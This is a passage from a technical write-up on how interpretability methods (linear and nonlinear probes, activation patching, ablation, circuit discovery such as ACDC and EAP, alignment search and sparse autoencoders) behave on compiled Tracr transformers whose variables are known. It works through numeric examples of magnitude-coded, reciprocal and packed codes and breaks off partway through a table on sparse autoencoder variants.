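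### From activations to a score

A test on a compiled network has five steps:

1. Run the network on many inputs and record the activations at one place, such as the residual stream after the first MLP, at every position except the beginning-of-sequence token.
2. Choose the form of the probe, for example a linear regression, a yes/no classifier, a softmax over all values or a small MLP.
3. Run the RASP program on the same inputs to get the labels. For intermediate variables that have no name in the program, take the labels from the Craft model.
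4. Fit the probe on some of the inputs and score it on the rest. The usual score for a number is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variable's variance. It is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that always predicts the average.
5. Compare the result with the program. The score should rise at the layer that writes the variable, and the probe's weights should point along the variable's directions.

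Step 4 needs care because compiled networks have few distinct inputs. With four tokens and four positions, `frac_prevs` has 256 inputs and only seven possible outputs, so a random split puts many of the same activation vectors in both parts.

Holding out a whole value is a stricter test than a random split, on which the one-hot and proportional codes both score perfectly. Suppose a variable takes the values 0 to 4 and the training data contains only 0 to 3. On a proportional code, a linear regression predicts 4 correctly. On a one-hot code, the direction for 4 was never active during training, so a regression that keeps its weights small predicts 1.5, the average of the training values. On the reciprocal code 1/(1 + *w*), the regression predicts about 2.65.

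### What each form of probe can read

The table shows the best result from three probes that read only the directions holding the variable. All values are equally common. The one-hot, proportional and reciprocal codes represent a number from 0 to 4, and the packed code *a* + 0.1*b* represents two independent digits from 0 to 9.

| Probe | One-hot | Proportional | Reciprocal | Packed, reading *a* | Packed, reading *b* |
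|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, R² | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Yes/no probe for a middle value | works | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Softmax over all values, accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | at most 19% |

The yes/no probe computes one weighted sum and compares it with a threshold. For the question "is the value 2?", a one-hot code needs only a weight on the direction for 2. On a proportional code, a single threshold can't separate 2 from the values on both sides of it. The best logistic fit predicts a 0.2 probability of "yes" for every value, so the probe always answers no. It is still right 80% of the time, which could look like partial success.

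The same kind of probe works for 0 and 4 because they are at the ends of the line. A researcher who trained one yes/no probe for each value could therefore conclude that the network represents 0 and 4 but not 1, 2 or 3.

A softmax probe divides the line into one interval per value, and it needs large weights where the values are close together. For the correct class to score 5 higher than its neighbour, the weights of neighbouring classes must differ by 10 on a proportional code. On the reciprocal code, which stores the counts 3 and 4 as 0.25 and 0.2, the weights for those two classes must differ by 200. A penalty on large weights, which is common when fitting probes, can make the probe fail on a variable that the network stores exactly.

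### Reciprocal and packed codes

The line fitted to the reciprocal code predicts the counts poorly, despite an R² of 0.81. Its predictions for the counts 0 to 4 are −0.39, 1.81, 2.54, 2.91 and 3.13, which round to 0, 2, 3, 3 and 3, so only two of the five are right.

The score also depends on the range of the data. For counts from 0 to 9, R² falls to 0.65, but for counts from 5 to 9 it is 0.98, because that part of the curve is nearly straight. If the regression predicts 1/(1 + *w*) instead of *w*, R² is 1. A researcher knows to try this label in a compiled network, but would have to guess it from many possibilities in a trained one.

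In the packed code, *a* accounts for nearly all the variation in the activation, so a linear regression predicts *a* with an R² of 1/1.01, or 0.99. Its predictions round to the correct digit for all 100 pairs. For *b*, R² is 0.01/1.01, and the predictions all lie between 4 and 5. A softmax probe classifies *b* correctly for at most 19 of the 100 pairs, because it assigns each digit a single interval on the line, but each digit's ten occurrences are spread along the whole line.

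An MLP probe can recover *b* by using a staircase function of the activation to find *a*, then subtracting *a*. Nineteen ReLU units are enough, with two for each of the staircase's nine steps and one to pass the activation through.

A more flexible probe may not help if it doesn't suit the code. Csordás and colleagues trained several probes on the state vectors of their GRUs, which store a sequence of tokens in layers of decreasing scale. In the networks with 48 and 64 dimensions, a linear probe recovered 1% of sequences, and an MLP probe recovered 2% and 4%. Both had to predict the whole sequence at once. A probe that reads and removes one token at a time, as the network does, recovered 92% and 97%.

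The linear probe recovered 89% of sequences in 64-dimensional networks trained without their own outputs as input, which store the tokens more linearly. The small size of the networks therefore does not explain the probe's failure. The special probe also recovered every sequence in the largest networks, where the linear probe reached 99%. As with the edits described earlier, the special probe's success is evidence for a packed code only where the linear probe fails.

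Flexible probes can also detect variables that a network doesn't need. *Excess Separability* (2026), a study of how to detect benchmark questions in a model's training data, reviews earlier work showing that a sufficiently expressive probe can recover any property that can be computed from the input. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) tested probes on small networks trained on arithmetic. In a network that computed *a*² − *b*², linear and nonlinear probes both found *a*² and −*b*², but not *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*, whose product gives the same answer. In a second experiment with two related tasks, only the nonlinear probe found evidence of a variable that neither task needed.

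### Finding a variable in the wrong place

Even a linear probe can find a variable before the network computes it. Suppose the four tokens of `frac_prevs` are equally likely and independent. The scores at each layer are then:

| Residual stream | `is_x`, linear probe | `frac_prevs`, linear probe | `frac_prevs`, any probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input encoding | 1 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| After the first MLP | 1 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
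| After the second attention layer | 1 | 1 | 1 |

`tokens:x` already gives a perfect score for `is_x` in the input encoding, so the scores across layers don't show where the network computes the variable.

The score for `frac_prevs` rises at the right layer, but it starts at 0.52. Before the attention head runs, each position contains information only about its own token and index. That token is included in the average, so it predicts the fraction fairly well, especially early in the sequence. An MLP probe can reach 0.68 by giving the token more weight at earlier positions.

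Magnitude codes are another reason a probe can detect a variable before the model computes it, because a linear probe can read any weighted sum of magnitude-coded variables as soon as those variables exist. The last MLP of `pair_balance` subtracts one fraction from another, but a linear probe with weights 1 and −1 gets an R² of 1 for the difference one layer earlier. Trained networks can show the same effect. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained small networks to track how deeply brackets are nested. The depth is a linear function of the running counts, the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones. In the transformer, a linear classifier read the depth almost perfectly from the first layer onwards.

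A probe can also find information that the program never uses. The directions for the tokens "a", "b" and "c" stay in the residual stream through the last layer, so a probe for whether a token is "a" is perfectly accurate at every layer, even though the output depends only on whether a token is "x".

The weights of a successful probe don't necessarily point along the variable's own direction. After the first MLP, a regression for `is_x` that keeps its weights small puts 3/7 on `is_x`, 3/7 on `tokens:x` and −1/7 on each of the other three tokens. It predicts `is_x` perfectly, but the cosine similarity between its weights and the `is_x` direction is only 0.65.

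*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar problem in language models. The study split activations into sparse autoencoder features, intervened on groups of these features, and compared the effects with those of intervening on random groups. Many of the features that a probe weighted heavily mostly affected the probe's prediction rather than the model's behaviour. A smaller set affected both, but the probe's weights alone did not identify it.

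### Controls

The standard way to check whether a probe is memorising its training data is to train it on meaningless labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang assigned each word type a random label and trained probes to predict it. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than MLP probes of similar accuracy. Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes this as the general pattern.

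On a compiled network, the result of this control depends on the code. Suppose the experimenter randomly reassigns the labels of the values 0 to 4, so that every 0 might become a 3. With a one-hot code, a linear regression can give each direction any label, so it fits every reassignment with an R² of 1. Its selectivity is 0, although the network does represent the variable. With a proportional code, the average R² over all reassignments is 0.25, so the selectivity is about 0.75. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found the same kind of dependence in language models, where accuracy on a control task fell substantially when a random model replaced the trained one. Control accuracy therefore does not measure the probe alone.

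Shuffling the labels of individual examples removes this dependence, because no code can then predict the labels of new inputs. This shuffle tests for leaks between training and test data but does not detect the early copies of `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.

For those, the useful reference is the score at a layer where the variable does not exist yet. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns this idea into a scale. The floor is the best R² that a chosen set of simple inputs allows, the ceiling is the best that the full input allows, and the normalised score is

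*U* = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The R² ceiling for `frac_prevs` is 1 because the program computes the fraction exactly from the input. The floor for a linear probe is 0.52 if the simple inputs are the position's own token and index. A probe that reached an R² of 0.8 in a retrained network would therefore have recovered about 58% of what the attention head adds.

Garg tested the scale on transformers that infer how much a true effect varies between studies, then estimate the effect from the studies' results. On a different kind of data, the R² for one intermediate quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and *U* rose from 0.78 to 0.82, so the lower R² did not indicate a worse representation. Garg also reanalysed four well-known probing studies of language models, using floors computed from the text alone. Some of the studies' claims held up, but the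 text itself largely explained others.

Experimenters can deal with correlated variables more directly by choosing inputs that remove the correlation. If every input has "a" as its fourth token and the probe is applied only at that position, the input encoding there is always the same. The R² for `frac_prevs` must then be 0 before the head runs, and it is 1 afterwards. *Excess Separability* recommends the related check of comparing the probe with the strongest classifier that can be built from surface features.

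Jiang checks for duplicates by deleting a direction from the activations and training a new probe on what remains. In the bracket-tracking transformer, the new probe's accuracy was 1.000, the same as before the deletion. In the smallest example, a network writes the same value twice, as (*y*, *y*), and the original probe reads only the first copy. After the second attention layer of `frac_prevs`, deleting the `is_x` direction leaves the `is_x` score at 1, because `tokens:x` is still there. Deleting the `frac_prevs` direction lowers the `frac_prevs` score from 1 to 0.52. Finding out which copy the network reads requires a causal test.

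### Probing numbers in language models

Recent studies of how language models store numbers face the same problems, but have no known answer to check against. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) compared four forms of probe on the vectors that open models assign to the integers from 0 to 999. A probe built on sine and cosine waves recovered the numbers with near-perfect accuracy in most models. It consistently beat a linear probe, a linear probe of the logarithm and a probe based on binary digits. The exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose number vectors show little of the wave pattern.

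Each model has a single vector for each number, so their probes had to predict numbers absent from the training data. This makes their random-label control stricter than the reassignment described above. When they permuted the vectors among the numbers, probe accuracy was 0, because the other numbers provided no information about the missing one. They acknowledge that the method requires knowing the code's structure in advance.

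*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) also found that linear probes did poorly on three-digit arithmetic, while other kinds of probe recovered the model's output accurately in deeper layers. One of these projects the activations onto a plane and reads the number from the angle.

Researchers disagree about whether models store size on a linear or a logarithmic scale. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) used PCA to find that the spacing between number representations shrinks as the numbers grow, and cautions that linear probes may miss this. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) suggests that both sides can be right, since a linear probe may succeed on a curved code that is nearly straight over a short range. The reciprocal code is an example, with an R² of 0.98 for counts from 5 to 9.

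A probe can have a very high R² and still make errors that matter. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) trained linear regressions to predict the base-2 logarithm of numbers written as decimals or in scientific notation. R² exceeded 0.998 on synthetic prompts, but when two numbers differed by less than about 15%, comparing their predicted logarithms identified the larger one no better than chance.

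The result also depended on the data. A probe trained only on decimals had an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on decimals. On text from scientific papers, R² was 0.51, possibly because numbers with different roles occupy different subspaces. A separate classifier identified the larger of two numbers from the models' activations with over 90% accuracy, while the models answered correctly only 50–70% of the time.

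A low score is just as hard to interpret. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) studied a transformer trained to follow chains of variable assignments, and probed it at the end of each line for the current values of all 26 possible variables. At the best layer, the probe gave the right value only 30.87% of the time and the complete set of values 8.90% of the time, although the model performed the task well. Activation patching did trace the relevant values through the network. The probe may have failed because the model never collects all the variables in one place, which the task does not require.

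## Testing activation patching and circuit discovery

A probe for `is_x` scores perfectly on either of two sets of directions in the `frac_prevs` network, but the attention head reads only one of them. Patching can show which one, because the experimenter can change one set and leave the other alone.

### An intervention with a known answer

If *t* counts positions from 1, the network's output at position *t* is the average of `is_x` so far:

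`frac_prevs`(*t*) = (1/*t*) · Σₛ `is_x`(*s*), summed over all *s* up to *t*

Changing `is_x` by δ at one position changes the output at that position and every later position *t* by δ/*t*, counting bos as position 0. On bos, x, a, c, x, setting `is_x` to 1 at the "a" raises the last three outputs by 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, so the outputs after bos change from 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 to 1, 1, 2/3, 3/4.

An experimenter can take the 1 from the input x, x, c, x. The table shows the compiled network's output when the experimenter replaces different activations at the second position with their values on that input.

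| Activation replaced | Where | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Token directions | input encoding | 1, 1, 2/3, 3/4 |
| Token directions | after the first MLP | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
| `is_x` | after the first MLP | 1, 1, 2/3, 3/4 |
| `is_x` | after the second attention layer | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
| `frac_prevs` | after the second attention layer | 1, 1, 1/3, 1/2 |

The token directions matter only until the first MLP has read them, and `is_x` matters only until the head has read it. In the last row, only one output changes, because nothing passes the fraction on to other positions.

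A magnitude-coded variable can also be set to values that the program never produces. Setting `is_x` to 0.5 at the "a" gives 1, 3/4, 1/2, 5/8, halfway between the original and the patched output at every position, as expected when a linear step reads a proportional code. If an MLP with buckets read the variable, the output would stay the same and then jump as the value changed.

Patching a direction other than the variable's own can also produce the correct output. The regression for `is_x` from the section on probes spreads its weights over `is_x` and the token directions, and its cosine similarity with the `is_x` direction is only 0.65. Swapping the activation along the regression's direction still raises `is_x` by exactly 1 in this example. The swap also raises `tokens:x` by 1 and lowers the other token directions by 1/3 each, but no later component reads them, so the output is exactly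 right. Adding a fixed amount would reveal the difference, because one unit along the `is_x` direction raises `is_x` by 1, while one unit along the regression's direction raises it by 0.65.

### Ablating a number

Ablation is meant to remove a variable, but a variable stored as a magnitude has no activation that means "no value". The next table shows what the usual replacement activations represent when all values are equally common. The reciprocal code stores a count *w* from 0 to 9 as 1/(1 + *w*), and the packed code stores two digits as *a* + 0.1*b*.

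| Code | Zero stands for | The mean stands for |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot digit | no value | a tenth of every value |
| Proportional digit | the digit 0 | 4.5, halfway between 4 and 5 |
| Reciprocal count | the largest count on the MLP's list | a count of about 2.4, although the average count is 4.5 |
| Packed digits | *a* = 0 and *b* = 0 | 4.95, halfway between the pairs 4, 9 and 5, 0 |

Zero ablation sets a proportional variable's value to zero, so it has no effect where the value is already zero, even if the network depends heavily on the variable. In `pair_balance`, zeroing both bracket fractions makes the network output the value for perfect balance.

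The mean is often a number the program never produces, and in the table it falls on a bucket boundary for the proportional and packed codes. An MLP that reads the proportional digit returns the output for 4 if the sample mean is 4.49 and the output for 5 if it is 4.52. The ablation result then depends on which inputs the experimenter averaged.

Both ablations can also understate a variable's importance. Suppose `frac_prevs` feeds the MLP from earlier that outputs 1 where the fraction is above 0.6, and the four tokens are equally likely. The average fraction is 1/4, so replacing the fraction with zero or with its mean makes every output 0. This is wrong at only the 13% of positions where the program outputs 1, even though the output depends only on the fraction. Patching in the fraction from a random input changes 21% of the outputs, and choosing pairs of inputs with different answers raises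 this to 100%.

Gupta and colleagues found similar differences in the InterpBench networks. In their `frac_prevs` network, replacing the output of either component in the circuit with its output on another input changed the answer every time. Replacing it with its mean changed the answer 71% of the time for one component and 80% for the other. Replacing it with zero changed the answer 72% and 97% of the time, respectively.

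The most extreme case is a network that detects spam words. Its one circuit component had an effect of 100% when patched from another input, 22% under mean ablation and 0% under zero ablation, so zero ablation alone would have suggested that the component does nothing. This may be because other parts of the network, such as the token's own encoding, weakly favour the right answer. They would determine the output when the component contributes nothing, but not when it supports a wrong answer.

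### Gradients and flat steps

Patching every component separately takes one run of the network for each. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from a gradient, which measures how a chosen score *m* responds to a very small change in each activation:

estimated effect = (*a*(source) − *a*(base)) · ∂*m*/∂*a*, with the gradient taken at the base

If *m* is an output of `frac_prevs`, the estimate is exact for `is_x`. The gradient of the output at position *t* with respect to an earlier `is_x` is 1/*t*, as in the formula above.

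The estimate fails when an MLP sorts a magnitude into buckets. In the threshold example, the output rises from 0 to 1 over an interval of width 0.01 just above a fraction of 7/12, and is flat everywhere else. Every fraction that a four-token input can produce lies on a flat part, so the gradient is zero. If the base input has a fraction of 1/2 and the source input has a fraction of 1, the estimated effect is 0 but the actual effect is 1.

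The opposite error occurs where buckets are narrow. In a counting network for seven tokens, a count of 6 sits on the slope of its bucket edge, as explained in the section on compilation, and the gradient there is −100. For a source with a count of 0, the estimated change in the count is −86, but the actual change is about −6.

Attention scores cause the same kind of error because the compiler multiplies them by 100. At the "a" in x, a, c, x, the head splits its weight equally between the first two positions. The gradient of the output with respect to the "x" score before multiplication is 25. Deselecting the "x" would lower that score from 1 to 0, so the estimated change in the output is −25, while the true change is −0.5. For a position that the program does not select, the gradient is nearly zero, although selecting it would change the average.

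This argument assumes that the numerical MLPs are flat between their edges. Lindner and colleagues call these MLPs piecewise linear approximations in their main text, but their appendix describes the bucket construction. A staircase with steep edges fits both descriptions. Linear interpolation between the listed values would fit only the main text, and its gradient would not be zero. Anyone relying on this argument should therefore check the compiled network's gradient at its listed values.

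Integrated gradients reduce the problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the base and the source. In the threshold example, if the points lie along the activation itself, ten evenly spaced points from 1/2 to 1 all miss the jump, so the estimate is still 0. With fifty points, exactly one lands on the jump, and the estimate is 0.5 × 100/50 = 1, which is correct.

The gradient can also be zero because of the score, even without a flat step. If *m* is the squared distance between the output and the correct answer, its gradient is zero whenever the network is exactly right, as a compiled network nearly always is. If *m* is the absolute error, its slope is 1 or −1, depending on whether the output is slightly too high or too low, so estimates with opposite signs can cancel when the experimenter averages over inputs.

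### Circuit discovery on Tracr networks

Circuit discovery automates the search for the components and connections that a network uses for a task. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, the patching method from the section on retraining. ACDC works backwards from the output, testing one connection at a time. It replaces the activation passed along the connection with one from a "corrupted" input, which does not elicit the behaviour under study, and removes the connection if the effect falls below the threshold.

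They compared it with two older methods they had adapted to the same problem. Subnetwork probing learns a mask over the network's components by gradient descent, with a penalty for keeping too many. Head importance scoring ranks components by a gradient-based score and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

Two of their test networks were compiled with Tracr, one from `frac_prevs` and one from a program that reverses a list. For each method, they varied the setting that controls the circuit's size and plotted the share of true connections found against the share of false ones included. The area under this curve, or AUC, is 1 for a method that ranks every true connection above every false one and about 0.5 for random guessing.

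ACDC did poorly on both Tracr tasks when it patched with corrupted activations, although its AUC on the reversal task was still higher than the other two methods'. When Conmy and colleagues patched with zeros instead, ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly at any threshold above zero. They concluded that the methods are very sensitive to the choice of corrupted inputs.

The construction of `frac_prevs` suggests one reason. The head has to read the position directions to know which tokens come earlier. If the base and corrupted inputs have the same length, these directions have the same values in both, so patching them changes nothing and ACDC removes the connection. Setting them to zero does break the head. Every score except that of the beginning-of-sequence token becomes zero, so the head attends only to that token and outputs 0. Zero ablation is therefore a poor test of what value a magnitude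 has, but it can reveal that the network depends on a constant, which patching from another input cannot do if the constant is the same in both inputs.

A perfect result is easier to achieve on a compiled transformer than on a trained one, because zeroing the compiled transformer's idle components cannot affect its output.

### Scores on InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues repeated the comparison on 16 retrained networks with five methods: ACDC, subnetwork probing with a mask over components, subnetwork probing with a mask over connections, edge attribution patching (EAP), and EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), using ten points. EAP scores all connections by the gradient estimate above. In scoring, the researchers treated each attention head as one unit.

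The table compares the other four methods with ACDC. The effect size is the probability that a randomly chosen AUC from ACDC is higher than one from the other method, so 0.5 means no difference. Gupta and colleagues call an effect small from 0.56 and large above 0.71.

| Method compared with ACDC | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 0.028 | 0.541 |
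| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.555 |

ACDC clearly beat plain EAP and component-level subnetwork probing. Gupta and colleagues also call it substantially better than connection-level subnetwork probing, but an effect size of 0.541 is too small to support that. They report using an unpaired test, which would give a p-value of about 0.7 for an effect this small with 16 scores per method. The published p-values match a paired test, which compares the methods task by task. ACDC probably scored slightly higher on most tasks, by margins much smaller than the differences between tasks.

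Gupta and colleagues infer from a p-value of 0.099 that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but a test on 16 networks can miss a real difference.

They suggest that the retrained networks' very small gradients could explain the weaker results of plain EAP and subnetwork probing, which both rely on gradients. This fits EAP's use of cross-entropy loss on the categorical tasks, since the gradient of that loss shrinks towards zero as the network's probability for the right answer approaches 1. The flat steps in a compiled MLP are a different cause of small gradients, and the retrained networks need not have them.

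Only two of the 16 networks have a numerical output, so the scores come mainly from circuits with categorical outputs. ACDC had a lower AUC for connections on the retrained networks than on the compiled ones, with five exceptions.

### Newer methods and language models

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces CircuitLasso, a newer method that uses neither patching nor gradients. It records activations on ordinary inputs and fits a regression that predicts each component's activations from those of earlier components. A penalty pushes most of the regression weights to zero, and the remaining ones form the circuit.

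They tested CircuitLasso on the same 16 networks and on InterpBench's network for indirect object identification (IOI). Their score counts the differences between the discovered circuit and the true one. CircuitLasso was as accurate as EAP and EAP-IG and ran in a fraction of the time. They left comparisons with subnetwork probing and other methods that learn masks to future work.

For magnitude-coded variables, the regression fits the whole range of inputs at once, so it can detect a dependence that a gradient misses on a flat step. But it cannot separate variables that always have the same value. After the first MLP of `frac_prevs`, `is_x` and `tokens:x` are equal on every input, so the regression fits equally well, with the same penalty, however it divides its weight between them. An intervention is needed to show which one the head reads.

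Recent comparisons on language models, whose true circuits are unknown, rank the methods differently. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, compared the methods on IOI in GPT-2 small, with each method selecting whole components. It used the published circuit as the reference and measured faithfulness as performance with everything outside the discovered circuit set to zero.

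| Method | Share of published heads found | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.600 | 0.883 |
| EAP-IG | 0.600 | 0.698 |
| ACDC | 0.133 | 0.039 |

ACDC also took about 50 times as long as EAP. These figures come from a single random seed, and the faithfulness score depends on zero ablation, which has the problems described above.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports the opposite order for connections in a different task, with ACDC ahead of EAP-IG. In the four larger models, EAP-IG circuits the same size as ACDC's kept 2–15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC's kept 79–99%. EAP-IG circuits needed 1.5 to 5 times as many connections as ACDC's to be similarly faithful.

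The two studies differ in task, model, type of circuit and score, so they do not directly contradict each other. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) uses a more controlled setup. In each of 30 repetitions, it runs EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and connection-level subnetwork probing on the same 100 prompts and compares circuits of a matched size. One of its four tasks, an InterpBench network, has a known answer, and the other three are language tasks. *MIB* cautions that tasks with known circuits are relatively simple, because people wrote the circuits by hand.

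### Learned alignment maps

All of these methods find components or connections. Distributed alignment search (DAS) comes closer to testing the encoding because it looks for a variable's directions inside a component. It trains an orthogonal matrix that maps the activations to new coordinates, so that swapping a variable's coordinates has the effect the program predicts.

A search for a single coordinate suits a variable with its own direction, such as `is_x`, even after a random rotation of the residual stream. As the regression example showed, the search may return a mixture of the variable's direction and others that change along with it. It is also trained with gradients, so it can stall if the network reads the variable only through a step function, whose gradient is zero where the function is flat.

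No linear map can separate variables packed into the digits of a single activation. Suppose the activation is 3.7 on the base input, encoding the digits 3 and 7, and 5.2 on the source input. Replacing only the first digit should give 5.7, but swapping along the direction gives 5.2 because it carries over both digits.

A nonlinear map can separate them if the activations have a spare coordinate *y* that is always 0. Let *g*(*x*) be the largest whole number not above *x*. The map has two steps:

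1. Add *g*(*x*) to *y*, so that *y* holds the first digit.
2. Subtract *y* from *x*, so that *x* holds a tenth of the second digit.

The base becomes *x* = 0.7, *y* = 3 and the source becomes *x* = 0.2, *y* = 5. Replacing the base's *y* with the source's and reversing the steps gives 0.7 + 5 = 5.7, as required. The map is exactly reversible, so it loses no information.

The difficulty is learning such a map from data. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without limits on the map, DAS can align any algorithm for a task with any network that solves the task. Their proof also assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that every layer keeps different inputs distinct and can produce every output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

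If every input leaves a distinct activation, a flexible enough map can identify the input and rearrange the activations so that every swap produces the output the algorithm predicts. The match is therefore not evidence of how the network computes its answer. An uncompressed Tracr network gives every input a distinct activation because the compiler keeps the token and position directions in every layer. The compressed `frac_prevs` network doesn't, because it no longer distinguishes a, b and c.

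Sutter and colleagues tested whether training can find such maps in practice. In one experiment, a small network took two pairs of vectors and decided whether the vectors were equal in both pairs or in neither. They scored each map by how often the network's answer after a swap matched the algorithm's. With linear maps, the score for two of the tested algorithms fell sharply in the third layer, suggesting that the variables were easier to locate in earlier layers. With nonlinear maps, the difference between layers disappeared. The most complex maps scored over 80% even on networks with random weights.

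They found the same for IOI in language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models. They also aligned it near-perfectly with the largest model at every stage of training, although that model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model. But the nonlinear maps failed when the test sentences used names absent from the training data.

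This weakens nonlinear DAS as a remedy for packed codes. The map in the digit example is correct, but a flexible map could score equally well on a network that doesn't store the digits that way. A compiled network allows controls for this. One is to train the same kind of map on a network with random weights, or for a variable the program never computes, and see whether it also succeeds. Another is to train the map on 80 of the 100 digit pairs and test it on the other 20, where a map that has memorised the training pairs should fail.

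A researcher who suspects a packed code can also restrict the map. The two steps above then leave only the scales of the digits to fit, which gives the map far less freedom than a general reversible network. Csordás and colleagues similarly restricted the onion edit they used on their recurrent networks to one scale for each position and one vector for each token. The drawback is that the researcher has to guess the form of the code before testing it.

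## Testing sparse autoencoders

Probes, patching and alignment maps require the researcher to choose a variable in advance, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. An SAE recovers a magnitude-coded variable if one latent's direction matches the variable's direction and that latent's activation rises in proportion to the variable's value. Both conditions are easy to check in a compiled network. The usual SAE training objective makes the second condition harder to meet.

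### Shrinkage

A standard SAE minimises the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the activations (the L1 penalty). Each dictionary direction has length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty for free with longer directions and smaller activations. Suppose a network stores the value *v* along one such direction and a latent has exactly that direction. If the latent's activation is *z*, the loss is

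(*v* − *z*)² + λ*z*

The slope of the loss with respect to *z*, −2(*v* − *z*) + λ, is zero at *z* = *v* − λ/2. Activations cannot be negative, so the best *z* is 0 if *v* is below λ/2. At λ = 0.2, the values 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1 become 0.9, 0.4, 0.15 and 0.

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) calls this effect shrinkage and gives the example of an SAE with λ = 1 that rebuilds a feature of size 1 as 1/2. An ordinary SAE encoder can compute this optimum exactly, using a ReLU with a bias of −λ/2. *Saturating Auto-Encoders* (2013) had already pointed out that a ReLU with a bias acts as a shrinking function of this kind.

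Shrinkage subtracts a constant, so rescaling does not undo it. Multiplying by 10/9 restores 0.9 to 1 but turns 0.15 into 0.17 instead of the original 0.25. Adding 0.1 to every non-zero activation restores the three larger values but not the value 0.1, which shrinkage reduced to zero.

Most SAEs also learn a decoder bias, a constant vector added to every reconstruction. If the bias contributes *c* along the variable's direction, the latent only has to supply the rest, and its best activation is *v* − *c* − λ/2. Suppose a researcher trains an SAE with λ = 0.2 on the output of the `frac_prevs` head, which contains only that variable. With four equally likely tokens and four positions, the fraction is above zero at 49% of positions, and the best *c* is about 0.095. The fractions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 give activations of 0.80, 0.30, 0.14 and 0.05. The activation for 1/2 is more than five times the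 activation for 1/4, although the fraction is only twice as large.

The reconstruction is *v* − 0.1 whatever the bias, and this error can change the network's output. In the version of `frac_prevs` that outputs 1 above a fraction of 0.6, the bucket edge is at 7/12, or 0.583. Replacing the activation 2/3 with its reconstruction, 0.567, changes the output from 1 to 0.

### Values that the latents hide

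In a proportional code, a latent can be off because the digit is 0, because there is no digit, or because shrinkage has reduced a small non-zero value to zero. The activation alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

Signed variables need two latents because latent activations cannot be negative. The output of `pair_balance` ranges from −1 to 1, so the SAE would use one latent for an excess of opening brackets and another, pointing the opposite way, for an excess of closing brackets. An analyst who did not know the program could mistake them for two separate features that never occur together.

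A variable that is rarely zero can split in the same way even if it is never negative. For example, a proportional digit might take each value from 0 to 9 equally often, with λ = 0.2. A single latent with no decoder bias has an average loss of 0.89. With the bias at 4.5 and two opposite latents for the digits above and below it, the average loss falls to 0.49 because the activations are smaller. Digit 7 gives 2.4 on one latent, and digit 2 gives 2.4 on the other. The two latents together determine the digit, but a linear fit from either one alone has an R² of 0.79.

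The reciprocal code 1/(1 + *w*) does worse. For counts from 0 to 9 and the same λ, the best bias is about 0.2, close to the values of most counts. The latent's activation is 0.70, 0.20 and 0.03 for the counts 0, 1 and 2, and 0 for the counts 3 to 9. A smaller λ would separate more of the counts but encourage sparsity less.

Descriptions of latents can also omit the value. Researchers often describe a latent by the inputs that activate it and score the description with F1, which combines precision (how often the description holds when the latent is active) and recall (how often the latent is active when the description holds). The `frac_prevs` latent above is active exactly where an "x" has already appeared. That description would get an F1 of 1 but leave out the fraction, which is all the variable is meant to represent. *Order by Scale* calls for re-examining interpretability methods with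 activation values in mind, for a similar reason.

The values of a packed code *a* + 0.1*b* lie on one line, so no latent can represent *b* separately. Shrinkage also prevents us from reading *a* and *b* from the digits of a latent's activation. For example, with no bias and λ = 0.2, the pair (3, 7) gives an activation of 3.6, which reads as 3 and 6, and the pair (3, 0) gives 2.9, which reads as 2 and 9.

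### TopK, JumpReLU and gated autoencoders

Several newer variants remove the L1 penalty or limit what it affects. TopK keeps the *k* largest activations and sets the rest to zero, with no penalty on size. JumpReLU passes an activation through unchanged if it is above a threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. In the gated SAE of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, one part of the encoder selects which latents are active and another estimates their size, and the L1 penalty applies only to the selection.

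The table shows the best activations when the vector contains only one variable and the decoder bias is zero. The JumpReLU activations are based on a training loss that adds a fixed penalty of 0.04 for every active latent. Dropping a value *v* adds *v*² to the error, so keeping it lowers the loss only when *v* is above 0.2.

| Variant | *v* = 1 | *v* = 0.5 | *v* = 0.25 | *v* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
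| ReLU with L1 penalty, λ = 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0 |
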